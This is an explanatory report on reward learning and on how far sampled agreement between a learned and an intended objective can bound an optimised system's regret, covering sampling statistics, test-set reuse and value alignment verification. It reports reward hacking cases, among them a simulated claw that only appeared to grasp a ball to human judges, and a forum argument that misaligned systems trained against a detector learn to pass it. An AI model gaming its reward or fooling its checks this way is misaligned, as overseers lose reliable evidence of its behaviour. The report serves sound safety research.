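# Does agreement between learned and intended objectives on sampled states bound what an optimised system does?

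## What does it mean for two objectives to agree on sampled states?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns, largely by trial and error, to act in ways that earn a high numerical reward. The reward is easy to write down for chess, where a win can score 1 and a loss 0. But nobody knows how to write down a reward for most of what people want from a machine, such as a helpful answer or a tidy kitchen. Developers therefore estimate a reward function from data about human preferences and train the system to score highly on that estimate.

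The intended objective, R, is the reward function that expresses what people want. The learned objective, R̂ (read "R-hat"), is the reward function learned from the data, which the system optimises. Nobody can compare the two everywhere, because R exists only in people's judgments and there are far too many situations to judge. Developers can collect human judgments on a sample of situations and check R̂ against them. If the two agree on nearly the whole sample, what does that imply about a system that then searches for whatever scores highest under R̂?

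### The terms of a decision problem

The usual mathematical setting for this question is the Markov decision process, which models a task as a series of steps. The examples below use an imaginary robot that carries parcels around a warehouse.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The situation at one step | The robot is at shelf 12 with an empty tray |
| Action | Something the system can do in a state | Drive to shelf 13 |
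| Policy | A rule that says which action, or which whole plan, the system takes in each state | "With an empty tray, drive to the nearest waiting parcel" |
| Reward | A number for taking an action in a state, which may also depend on the state that follows | 1 for a parcel at the right door, 0 for anything else |
| Discount factor (γ) | A number below 1 that shrinks rewards for each step of delay | With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now counts as 0.81 |
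| Return | The discounted sum of rewards that a policy collects | One delivery now and one two steps later: 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 |
| Occupancy | The normalised, discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state and action | One step of charging, then sorting for ever: 0.1 charging, 0.9 sorting |
| Regret | The return, under R, of the best policy minus that of the policy chosen | The best policy returns 8, the chosen one 5: regret is 3 |

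Return and occupancy are two views of the same thing. Write d(s, a) for the occupancy of action a in state s:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. A policy's return is then its average reward, weighted by occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. If sorting earns 1 per step and charging earns nothing, the robot in the table has an average reward of 0.9 and a return of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which matches the sum 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …. So a policy's return depends on the reward only where that policy spends time. An error in R̂ for a room that one policy never enters does not affect that policy's score, but it can raise the score of another policy that does enter the room.

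### How a system gets a learned objective

The most common source of data is comparison. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which clip they preferred. A neural network then supplied R̂. The fitting procedure assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

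exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the sums of R̂ over the two clips. Equal sums give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings work on a similar principle: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts R̂ until the predicted preferences fit the recorded ones as well as possible, while a second process trains a policy to maximise R̂. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks.

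Developers of language models do much the same with pairs of written answers, and call the fitted R̂ a reward model. Besides rewards based on human verdicts, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards from another AI model acting as judge and from automatic checks such as unit tests on code. All of these rewards simplify what people want. For instance, a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem can give the same score to a valid argument and a lucky guess.

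A reward function can also be learned from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of someone doing the task, assumes that the person acts well according to some reward function, and looks for a function that would explain the behaviour. Many functions would. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of data, even with infinite data. If the demonstrator behaves optimally, the reward in states they never visit can take almost any value, with the main restriction that it must not make leaving the demonstrated path look worthwhile. Real demonstrators are rarely optimal, so in practice there are also errors in the assumed model of human behaviour.

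### Disagreement in the sample, disagreement on average, and regret

The inference from "the two objectives agreed when we checked" to "the system will do what we want" involves three separate quantities, which are easy to conflate.

A check begins with a test distribution D, the probability distribution from which someone draws states or plans for inspection. Disagreement on the sample is the mean absolute difference between R and R̂ over the n items actually drawn. It is the only one of the three that a tester observes directly. Average disagreement, written ε, is the mean absolute difference over the whole of D:

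ε = E[ |R(x) − R̂(x)| ], with x drawn from D.

Regret belongs to a later stage, after the system has optimised R̂, and its unit is lost return under R.

Suppose testers draw 500 moments at random from the warehouse robot's logs for last month, and R and R̂ agree on all of them. In the full logs, the robot blocks a fire door at one moment in 5,000, and there R gives 0 while R̂ mistakenly gives 1. They agree at every other moment, so their average disagreement is 0.0002. A delivery takes ten steps and earns 1 under R̂, while blocking the door earns 1 at every step. A robot trained to optimise R̂ therefore goes to the fire door and stays there. It delivers nothing, and its regret is everything a good policy would have earned under R.

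Ordinary statistics is enough to get from the sample to ε, but not from ε to regret, because the optimised policy spends its time in different states from those in the logs. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object to test sets for this reason. A test set can only validate a reward function on the distribution it was drawn from, and optimisation necessarily changes the distribution. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, make the same point about systems that stay partly tied to a reference policy, meaning a known policy from which training starts. Small prediction error under the reference distribution does not by itself control the value of the resulting policy, because optimisation puts extra weight on regions where the learned reward is high, and mild errors there can come to matter more.

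Experiments also provide evidence of the gap. In one test, Christiano and colleagues fitted R̂ only to comparisons from the start of training and collected no more as the policy changed. On Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. They attribute the failure to the change in the states the agent visited as it learned, which meant that R̂ captured only part of the true reward. This is a mild case of reward hacking, or scoring well on the learned objective while doing badly on the intended one. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a clearer case, in which human feedback was supposed to teach a simulated claw to grab a ball. The policy instead learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball,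 where it looked to the human judges like a successful grasp.

Most tests of reward models measure not numerical differences but accuracy, which is the proportion of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as people do (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*). Like disagreement, accuracy has one value for the pairs in the benchmark and another for the distribution they come from, and neither measures regret. The benchmark value may be misleading if the benchmark's answers differ a lot from those that the model under training produces.

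The same paper also shows that even a reward model with perfect accuracy can lead to very slow progress if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the language model is likely to produce, because the gradient that training follows is then close to zero. This problem comes from the search rather than the ranking. To separate the two sources of error, it helps to begin with a perfect optimiser, which always finds the policy with the highest return under R̂. The question is then whether the disagreement found in n draws gives an upper bound on regret that holds either with certainty or with high probability.

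### Why equal numbers are not quite the right test

Two reward functions can differ at every state and still lead to exactly the same optimal behaviour. The simplest case is a change of units. If R̂ is 100 times R, every policy's return is multiplied by 100, so the best policy stays the best and regret is zero despite the large numerical difference. *STARC* (Skalse et al.) gives the opposite case, in which one reward function is R multiplied by a tiny positive number and the other is R multiplied by the negative of that number. The two are numerically almost identical but rank all policies in opposite orders.

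Potential shaping, a less obvious change, is equally harmless. Pick any function Φ that attaches a number, the "potential", to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are optimal. The reason is that the added terms cancel along any path. The discounted sum of the additions runs

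[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

and each positive term meets its negative in the next bracket. Only −Φ(s₀) survives, because the last term shrinks to nothing as the path grows longer (provided that Φ is bounded). The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same constant.

In the warehouse, let Φ be 10 in the charging room and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. R̂ then adds 9 to the reward for entering the room, subtracts 1 for each step of staying, and subtracts 10 for leaving. With discounting, these changes sum to zero whether the robot leaves at the next step (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0) or stays for ever (9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0). R̂ therefore creates no net incentive to charge, although a tester who looked only at single moves would conclude that it does, because it is wrong by as much as 10 on those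 moves.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that apart from positive rescaling, shaping is the only change to a reward function that is safe in every environment. In a known environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of positive rescaling, shaping, and changes that preserve the expected reward of each action in each state. *STARC* bases its measure of distance between reward functions on this result.

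If R and R̂ agree only on the best policy, that agreement can be fragile because it may not hold when the environment changes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. While A is available, the system behaves perfectly, so R̂ has zero regret in that environment. If A becomes unavailable, the system pursues C, the user's last choice.

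Ranking every outcome correctly is also not enough when chance is involved, because the best choice then depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. For example, three outcomes might have intended rewards (R) of 0, 0.5 and 1, and learned rewards (R̂) of 0, 0.9 and 1. The order is the same, so accuracy is 100%. But suppose the system must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. The gamble is worth 0.6 under both rewards, while the certain option is worth 0.5 under R and 0.9 under R̂. The system therefore takes the certain option, and its expected intended reward is 0.1 lower than if it had gambled.

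There are two ways to deal with these problems. Gleave and colleagues remove shaping with a standard averaging procedure, then measure the correlation between what remains of the two functions. Correlation ignores scale, so this removes the false alarms, but it is still taken over a chosen distribution of moves, so the result depends on which states that distribution covers. The cruder way is to fix the scale of R in advance, say from 0 to 1, and keep using the absolute difference. This rules out the pair of tiny opposite rewards. A large ε may still be a false alarm caused by rescaling or shaping, but the more worrying error is a small ε when the disagreement is real.

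### One million plans

The same worry arises in a much simpler case. A system must choose one plan out of a million, once. There are no later steps, so discounting doesn't matter. A plan's return is its reward, and its occupancy is the probability that the system picks it. The intended reward of each plan lies between 0 and 1, and the best plan has 0.9.

The learned objective R̂ equals the intended objective R on every plan outside a set B. On every plan in B, R̂ is 1 and R is 0. No plan outside B scores above 0.9 on either objective. The number of plans in B and the test distribution D are unspecified, so D may or may not give plans in B extra probability.

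Because the error on each plan in B is exactly 1, disagreement on the sample is the fraction of drawn plans that fall in B, and ε is the probability that a single draw from D falls in B. Regret is 0.9 minus the intended reward of the plan the system picks. If the plans outside B do not all have the same reward, rescaling R or adding a constant to it cannot remove the disagreement, because R̂ already matches R exactly on those plans.

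Real reward models tend to be slightly wrong in many places rather than only in B, and their errors have causes, such as a judge's preference for long answers. Putting all the error in B, though, leaves only two things that can vary, which are how much of the test distribution lies in B and how hard the system searches for a high score.

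## What can a given number of samples show?

A tester can check R̂ in the million-plan problem by drawing plans at random, asking people how good each one is and comparing their answers with R̂. Suppose the tester makes 3,000 draws, with every plan equally likely each time, and R and R̂ agree on every plan drawn. The draws could easily have missed a small set B of bad plans, so finding none in the sample doesn't show that B is empty. The tester needs to know how large B could be before a sample with no bad plans would be surprising.

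### The rule of three

If a fraction p of the test distribution lies in B, a single draw avoids B with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention counts a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for p gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n independent draws show no disagreement, then with 95% confidence the disagreeing share of the test distribution is at most about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

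The rule is best known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who claimed zero deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. They warned that a complication that has not happened yet may still happen.

If 3,000 draws contain no bad plans, the limit is 0.1%, so up to about 1,000 plans in a million could still be bad. The table gives the chance that 3,000 uniform draws all miss B.

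| Bad plans in B | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 500 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.01% |

The sample is good evidence that there aren't 3,000 bad plans, but almost no evidence that there isn't one. A perfect optimiser has a regret of 0.9 in every row because it picks whatever scores highest under R̂, so a single bad plan is enough to produce that regret.

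The 95% means that if the disagreeing share were above the limit, a tester would get a clean sample less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that B is below the limit. To state how likely it is that B is small, the tester also needs a prior, which is an estimate of how likely each size of B was before the test. Even priors meant to be neutral can give different results. After 3,000 clean draws, a prior that gives equal weight to every share from 0 to 1 implies an average of 333 bad plans, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, implies 167. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend putting all the available information into the prior, and warn that a deliberately cautious 95% limit can lead to a worse decision when someone relies on it later.

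Developers of language models run a similar test when they send a model harmful requests and count the harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AdvBench, a public set of 520 such requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 requests, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in 100 would get a clean result only 0.5% of the time, so the test reliably detects failures that common. A model that does so one time in 1,000 would get a clean result 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 requests, or about 30,000 if the failure rate is one in 10,000.

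Even a low failure rate can also produce many failures when a model is used heavily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A model that passes 3,000 sampled tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.1%, which would mean a million failures in every billion queries. Users can therefore encounter failures that testing missed, even if their queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

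### When disagreement comes in degrees

Because real reward models are usually a little wrong in many places, a tester will rarely see a completely clean sample and needs a limit on the average disagreement, ε. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, provides one. If every disagreement lies between 0 and 1, and m is the mean disagreement over n independent draws, then for any margin t above zero

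P(ε ≥ m + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a margin of √(3/(2n)), which is about 0.022 for 3,000 draws. If the mean disagreement in the sample is 0.01, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is below about 0.032.

Halving the margin from Hoeffding's inequality takes four times as many draws. A margin of 0.001 would take about 1.5 million, whereas the rule of three gives the same figure from 3,000 draws with no disagreements. Hoeffding's inequality is much looser because it must hold even in the worst case, where disagreements vary widely from plan to plan and make the sample mean less reliable.

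Even an exact value for ε would not show how the error is spread across plans. An average disagreement of 0.03 could mean an error of 0.03 on each of the million plans, or an error of 1 on 30,000 plans and none on the rest. In the first case, an optimiser loses at most 0.06, because R̂ can overrate a worse plan by 0.03 and underrate the best one by 0.03. In the second case, it can lose 0.9. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same limit for both, because it depends only on the average.

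What the samples show also depends on how large the disagreements can be. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would burn down the warehouse, and that people would rate this at −1,000 while R̂ gives it an ordinary score near 0. Those plans alone add 0.1 to ε, but 3,000 draws will miss all of them about 74% of the time, and the tester will then see a mean disagreement near zero. The inequality still holds if the tester allows for disagreements of up to 1,000, but the margin becomes 1,000 times wider, about 22, which is too wide to be useful. So the tester has to know in advance how bad the worst case could be, and can't learn this from a sample that contains no bad cases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies tests of AI agents that act over many steps, similarly concludes that a test without failures limits risk only when combined with a model of how much harm failures would do.

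### What the numbers assume

Both results require independent draws. If the tester of the warehouse robot takes 3,000 moments from the logs in runs of 25 consecutive moments, many will be near-copies of each other. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the sample size by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 moments are then equivalent to roughly 880 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but clustering clearly raises the limit, because it makes a clean sample more likely at any given failure rate.

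A related mistake is to count prompts instead of the responses that users receive. Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts had led its model Claude 2 to give a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur notes that the company sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The published figures therefore give a failure rate per prompt but not per response.

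The labels also have to be correct. If human judges overlook half of the real disagreements, 3,000 clean draws are consistent with up to about 2,000 bad plans rather than 1,000. More samples can make up for this if the judges' mistakes are random, but not if they always overlook the same kind of disagreement. More footage from the same camera angle would not have helped the people who watched a simulated claw that only seemed to grasp a ball. This is a particular concern when the same judges supplied the data for R̂, because R̂ may have learned their mistakes, and the test will then count a shared error as agreement.

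The limit also applies only to the distribution that the tester drew from, and Kaur notes that extending it to any other distribution requires a further assumption. A clean sample of the robot's logs therefore didn't show how often the robot would block the fire door once it optimised R̂. There is some evidence that benchmarks differ from real use. Kaur compared the wording of two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from real users, and found the benchmark requests more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers write.

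Finally, developers must fix R̂ before they look at the test sample. *Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2023) explains why the standard results fail when someone evaluates a model on its own training data. In an extreme case, a reward model that has memorised the human ratings of the 3,000 test plans will agree with R on all of them, however large B is. The rule of three assumes that a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring if 1,000 plans were bad, but for this reward model the chance is 100%.

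### Choosing between objectives with the same test

Developers can break this last condition without training on the test sample. Suppose they have 20 candidates for R̂, each with 1,000 bad plans. Each has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 draws without a bad plan turning up. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Developers who test all 20 and keep one that passes will probably end up with a bad objective that passed the test.

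It is easy to correct for this if the developers list the candidates in advance. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which mathematicians call the union bound. With k candidates, the chance that any candidate with a disagreeing share of p passes is therefore at most k(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ ln(20k)/n.

With one candidate, this is the rule of three. For 3,000 draws, the limit is about 1,000 bad plans with one candidate, 2,000 with 20 candidates, 3,300 with 1,000 candidates and 5,600 with a million. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a test can cover a long list of them.

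If a neural network is trained on the test sample, the list includes every function that the network could represent. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. The formula then gives an upper limit in the millions for the share, which rules nothing out because no share can exceed 1. Networks often do much better on new data than this count would suggest, but the count does not guarantee that they will.

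Most practice lies in between. Developers test an objective, change it in light of the result and test again. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to extend the union bound to this case by counting the information that the test has revealed. Ten pass-or-fail results have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences, and each could have led the developers to a different objective. The limit is therefore about the same as for a list of 1,000 candidates. If the developers see exact scores instead, each score reveals more, so the number of possible objectives grows faster.

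An experiment in the same paper shows how quickly reusing a test set can make its scores misleading. There were 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 variables unrelated to the label, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The procedure kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the test set, because the procedure had also used that set to choose the variables.

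The simplest remedy is to draw a new sample for each new objective, but human judgments are expensive. Dwork and colleagues propose that developers instead check their results through a program that has access to the test set. The program reports only that the training and test results are close if they are, and otherwise returns the test result with random noise added. This reveals so little about the test set that developers can safely make a very large number of checks, provided that few of them find a difference.

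Ordinary reuse of test sets has often done less harm than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models that did better on old image-recognition test sets also did better on new ones, despite years of reuse. It attributes this to many models making similar predictions, so that a thousand of them count for far fewer than a thousand separate candidates. This is reassuring about average accuracy, which those benchmarks measure, but less so about rare errors, which a new test set of ordinary size would probably miss too.

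### Testing a system and training it to pass

The problem is sharpest for tests of whether a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what people intend. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment research), gives a numerical example. Developers have a list of ideas for training an AI system, and 90% of the ideas produce a misaligned one. They also have a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned systems fail.

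Suppose the developers train 1,000 systems and only then apply the test. About 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those also pass. A system that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test. The chance is still 50% if the developers train one system at a time, discard each one that fails and stop at the first that passes, because the test did not influence how any system turned out.

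Now suppose the developers train the systems with a penalty for failing the test. The post assumes that a small change to the network is enough to make a misaligned system pass while staying misaligned. Training will probably find that change, since it removes the penalty and changes almost nothing else. All 900 misaligned systems then pass along with the 100 aligned ones, so a system that passes still has a 10% chance of being aligned. The post acknowledges that this figure is based on a guess about how training behaves, not on a theorem.

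A reply on the same forum, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on the test can also make systems better. It starts from Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned system passes / chance that a misaligned system passes)

When the developers use the test only as a check, the odds before it are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 90% / 10% = 9, so the odds after a pass are even. If training on the test makes every system pass, the ratio falls to 1, and training would have to raise the share of aligned systems from 10% to 50% to match the check. It might, for example if the penalty shapes a system's values before the system can fake the answers. If the share rose to 75%, a system that passed would be more likely to be aligned than one that passed the check. The reply's conclusion is that neither approach is always better.

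This seems right, but once developers train on the test, a pass is no longer evidence about the new share of aligned systems, so they have to learn that share from some other source. The same trade-off applies to human judgments of plans. Developers with 6,000 judgments can use all of them to fit R̂, which may well make it more accurate, or hold back 3,000 to find out how accurate it is.

The 50% figure also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently, which the reply calls very unrealistic, since the same people tend to come up with them and may share misconceptions. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, in which case 20% of the ideas work, or too hard for any of them to work. On average, 10% of the ideas still work, and a system that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if ten systems fail and the eleventh passes, the eleventh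 has only about a 19% chance of being aligned, because the ten failures are evidence that none of the ideas work.

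## When can a short test certify that an agent's values match?

Random sampling always leaves some room for error. Even if 3,000 sampled plans include no bad ones, a thousand in a million could still be bad. A tester who chooses the questions and knows something about the form of the agent's reward function can sometimes do much better. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for one short set of questions that, like a driving test, can certify any agent that takes it. They show that such a test exists under certain assumptions, and that it can leave no chance of passing a misaligned agent.

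### What a pass has to mean

Brown and colleagues count an agent as aligned if its policy does nearly as well as possible under the intended objective R from every state:

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ τ for every state s

V*(s) is the highest return under R that any policy can achieve from state s, V(s) is the return that the agent's policy achieves from there, and τ is a tolerance. (The paper calls this property ε-value alignment, but this report uses τ because ε already stands for average disagreement.) If τ is zero, the agent is exactly aligned.

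The left-hand side is the regret of an agent that starts in s. Requiring this regret to be small in every state is much stricter than requiring it to be small from the usual starting point. For example, a warehouse robot might deliver every parcel when it starts at its charger, but block the fire door forever if someone puts it down near the door. This robot isn't aligned, even though its regret from the charger is zero.

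A test can pass a misaligned agent (a false positive) or fail an aligned one (a false negative). The aim is to find the smallest set of questions that keeps both error rates below chosen limits for every agent the test is meant for. Exact certification requires the tolerance and the false-positive rate to both be zero, which no random sample of a large problem can achieve.

### Turning good behaviour into inequalities

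The exact test rests on two assumptions. The first is that the agent is rational, which here means that it only takes actions that maximise its return under its own reward function R̂. This is the perfect optimiser of the earlier sections. The second is that R and R̂ are both weighted sums of the same k features, where a feature is a number that describes a state, such as 1 if a parcel has just arrived and 0 otherwise:

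R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

R̂(s) = ŵ₁φ₁(s) + … + ŵₖφₖ(s)

The tester knows the features φ and people's weights w, and wants to know whether the agent's weights ŵ lead to the right behaviour.

It would be too strict to demand that ŵ equal w, because only the direction of the weights matters, as *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) notes in using similar geometry to fit rewards to preferences. But it would be too lenient to ask only that the right policy be optimal under R̂. A reward of zero everywhere makes the right policy optimal, and every other policy too, so the agent could do anything. The test therefore has to establish that every policy that is optimal under R̂ is also optimal under R. Brown and colleagues build it as follows:

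1. Find a policy that is optimal under R.
2. For each state s and action a, work out Φ(s, a), the discounted total of each feature if the agent takes a in s and then follows that policy. Multiplying these totals by any set of weights gives the return under those weights.
3. In each state, pair every optimal action a with every suboptimal action b, and write down the inequality ŵ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0.
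4. Delete every inequality that follows from the others, which a standard technique called linear programming can identify.
5. Pass the agent if ŵ satisfies all the inequalities that remain.

Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half along a flat boundary, and the weights that pass lie on the correct side of every boundary. For these weights, any single departure from the right policy lowers the agent's return under R̂. By a standard result, a policy is optimal if no single departure improves it, so the right policy is optimal under R̂. A rational agent never departs from it, because departures are strictly worse.

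The proof has a gap when two actions are equally good under R. Suppose the warehouse robot can deliver a parcel at once, which is worth 5 under R, or enter a side room with two exits, each worth 4. The agent values the delivery at 5 and the first exit at 4, but it values the second exit at 10. If the policy in step 1 uses the first exit, the test's only inequality compares 5 with 4, and the agent passes. It then enters the side room and takes the second exit, which is worth 1 less than the delivery under R. The tester can close the gap by repeating steps 2 and 3 for every optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Such ties need two outcomes with different features and exactly equal value, so they may be rare, but a test must handle them to guarantee no false positives.

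### Four kinds of question

The tester works out the inequalities once, before testing any agent, and then has to find out enough about ŵ to check them. Brown and colleagues consider four kinds of question for doing this.

| What the agent reveals | Questions needed | How the tester uses the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 | Checks the inequalities directly |
| Its reward in a chosen state | At most k | Solves for the weights |
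| The return it expects from a state, or from an action in a state | At most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states that can follow one action | Recovers rewards by subtraction, then solves for the weights |
| Which of two trajectories (sequences of states) it prefers | Grows only logarithmically with the precision required, for random pairs | Treats each answer as an inequality on the weights |

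The return from an action is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected return from the next state, so subtracting the second term, as in the third row, leaves the reward.

The second row is most like sampling. Suppose the reward depends on three features of each moment: whether a parcel has just arrived at the right door, how many units of energy the robot is using, and whether it is blocking a fire door. The tester asks for R̂ at three moments.

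| Parcel delivered | Energy used | Door blocked | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The first answer gives a weight of 1 for a delivery, the second then gives −0.1 for a unit of energy, and the third gives 1 for blocking a door. With k unknown weights, k independent equations are enough to find them all. If one feature is always a combination of the others, the tester can drop it and needs fewer equations. The tester now knows R̂ in every state, including the untested ones, and can see that the robot would earn as much from blocking a door for one step as from a delivery.

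In the robot's logs, only one moment in 5,000 involves a blocked fire door, so a tester who drew moments at random would need 5,000 draws on average to find one, and 3,000 might not be enough. A tester who knows that the feature matters can ask about it directly, which is why three answers were enough here.

The first three kinds of question require an agent that can report its own rewards or expected returns and does so honestly. A trained language model usually has no list of reward weights it could report. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) tries to infer, from a language model's behaviour, a probability distribution over the objectives that might explain it. This gives an estimate of the weights, but not the certainty that the exact test requires.

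### Two questions for an island

Brown and colleagues apply the method to a small grid that represents an island. Reaching the goal cell gives a reward of 50 and ends the task, each land cell gives −1, and each water cell gives −50. The test consists of two preference questions. One checks that the agent prefers reaching the goal to visiting more land cells, and the other that it prefers land to water. Any agent that meets the assumptions and answers both correctly is exactly aligned on this grid.

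A simpler island shows where two such questions come from. It has three cells in a row, with water on the left, land in the middle and the goal on the right. The agent can step left, step right or wait, and γ is 0.9. The agent's weights for goal, land and water are G, L and W. The correct policy is always to step right.

On land, stepping right gives the agent L + 0.9G, while waiting for one step first gives L + 0.9L + 0.81G. Stepping right is better if

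0.1G > L.

In the water, the same comparison between leaving at once and waiting for a step gives

0.09G + 0.1L > W.

A third mistake is to step from land into the water. Stepping right is better than this if 0.19G − 0.9L > W. This inequality is the sum of the first two, so the test needs no separate question for it.

People's weights of 50, −1 and −50 satisfy both inequalities. An agent with weights of 50, 6 and −50 fails the first and would stay on land for ever, because staying earns 60 while going to the goal earns 51. An agent with weights of 50, −1 and 10 fails the second and would stay in the water.

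An agent with weights of 50, −1 and 0 passes, even though it gives water no penalty. The pass is correct because on this island the agent has no reason to enter the water and always takes the best route. The same agent could do badly on another island, where one water cell separates the starting cell from the goal and the only dry route crosses five more land cells. There it would wade through the water for a return of −5.5 under R, while the dry route gives about 21.9. The certificate is therefore valid only for the environment in which the agent was tested.

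### Certifying more than one environment

If the tester knows in advance which environments the agent will face, they can fix this by combining the inequalities from all of them. Asking more questions in one environment may not help. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Brown's group, proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several different reward functions consistent with that feedback. This happens when a second environment forces a trade-off between features that never arises in the first, as in the example where water was never a short cut.

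Their paper is about teaching a reward function, so the tester chooses which feedback to give, but the geometry is the same. They created 50 small grids and 50 mazes with lava, with one reward function for each family, and set aside a fifth of each for testing. Their method first chose environments that added new inequalities, then chose questions within them. The learned rewards had no regret on the unseen grids and almost none in the unseen mazes, whereas spreading the same number of questions evenly over the environments left noticeable regret. In the mazes, two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons between them revealed little. But the unseen environments came from the same generator as the others, so the experiment does not show that the rewards would transfer to a different kind of environment.

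Brown and colleagues also prove a much stronger result, that a two-question test can cover every environment with the same states and the same R, whatever its actions, rules of movement or starting points. The test doesn't require the reward to be linear in known features.

The test works by offering gambles. First, the tester rescales R so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best has 1. In every other state s, the agent then chooses between staying there for ever and a gamble that leads permanently to the best state or the worst. In the first environment, the chance of the best state is R(s) − m, where m is a small margin, so an agent that shares R should stay. In the second environment the chance is R(s) + m, so it should gamble. An agent that makes the right choice in every state of both environments must have a rescaled reward within m of R everywhere. (The exception is an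 agent that is indifferent between all states, which could pass by luck.)

Small errors in every state do limited damage, as with an error of 0.03 on each of a million plans. If R̂ is within m of R everywhere, it misjudges the return of any policy by at most m/(1 − γ), and the agent's regret is at most twice that. Setting m to τ(1 − γ)/2 therefore keeps the regret within the tolerance τ. For example, a tolerance of 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9 require a margin m of 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same margin would allow a regret of 10, so the tester has to set the margin for the highest discount factor the agent might face.

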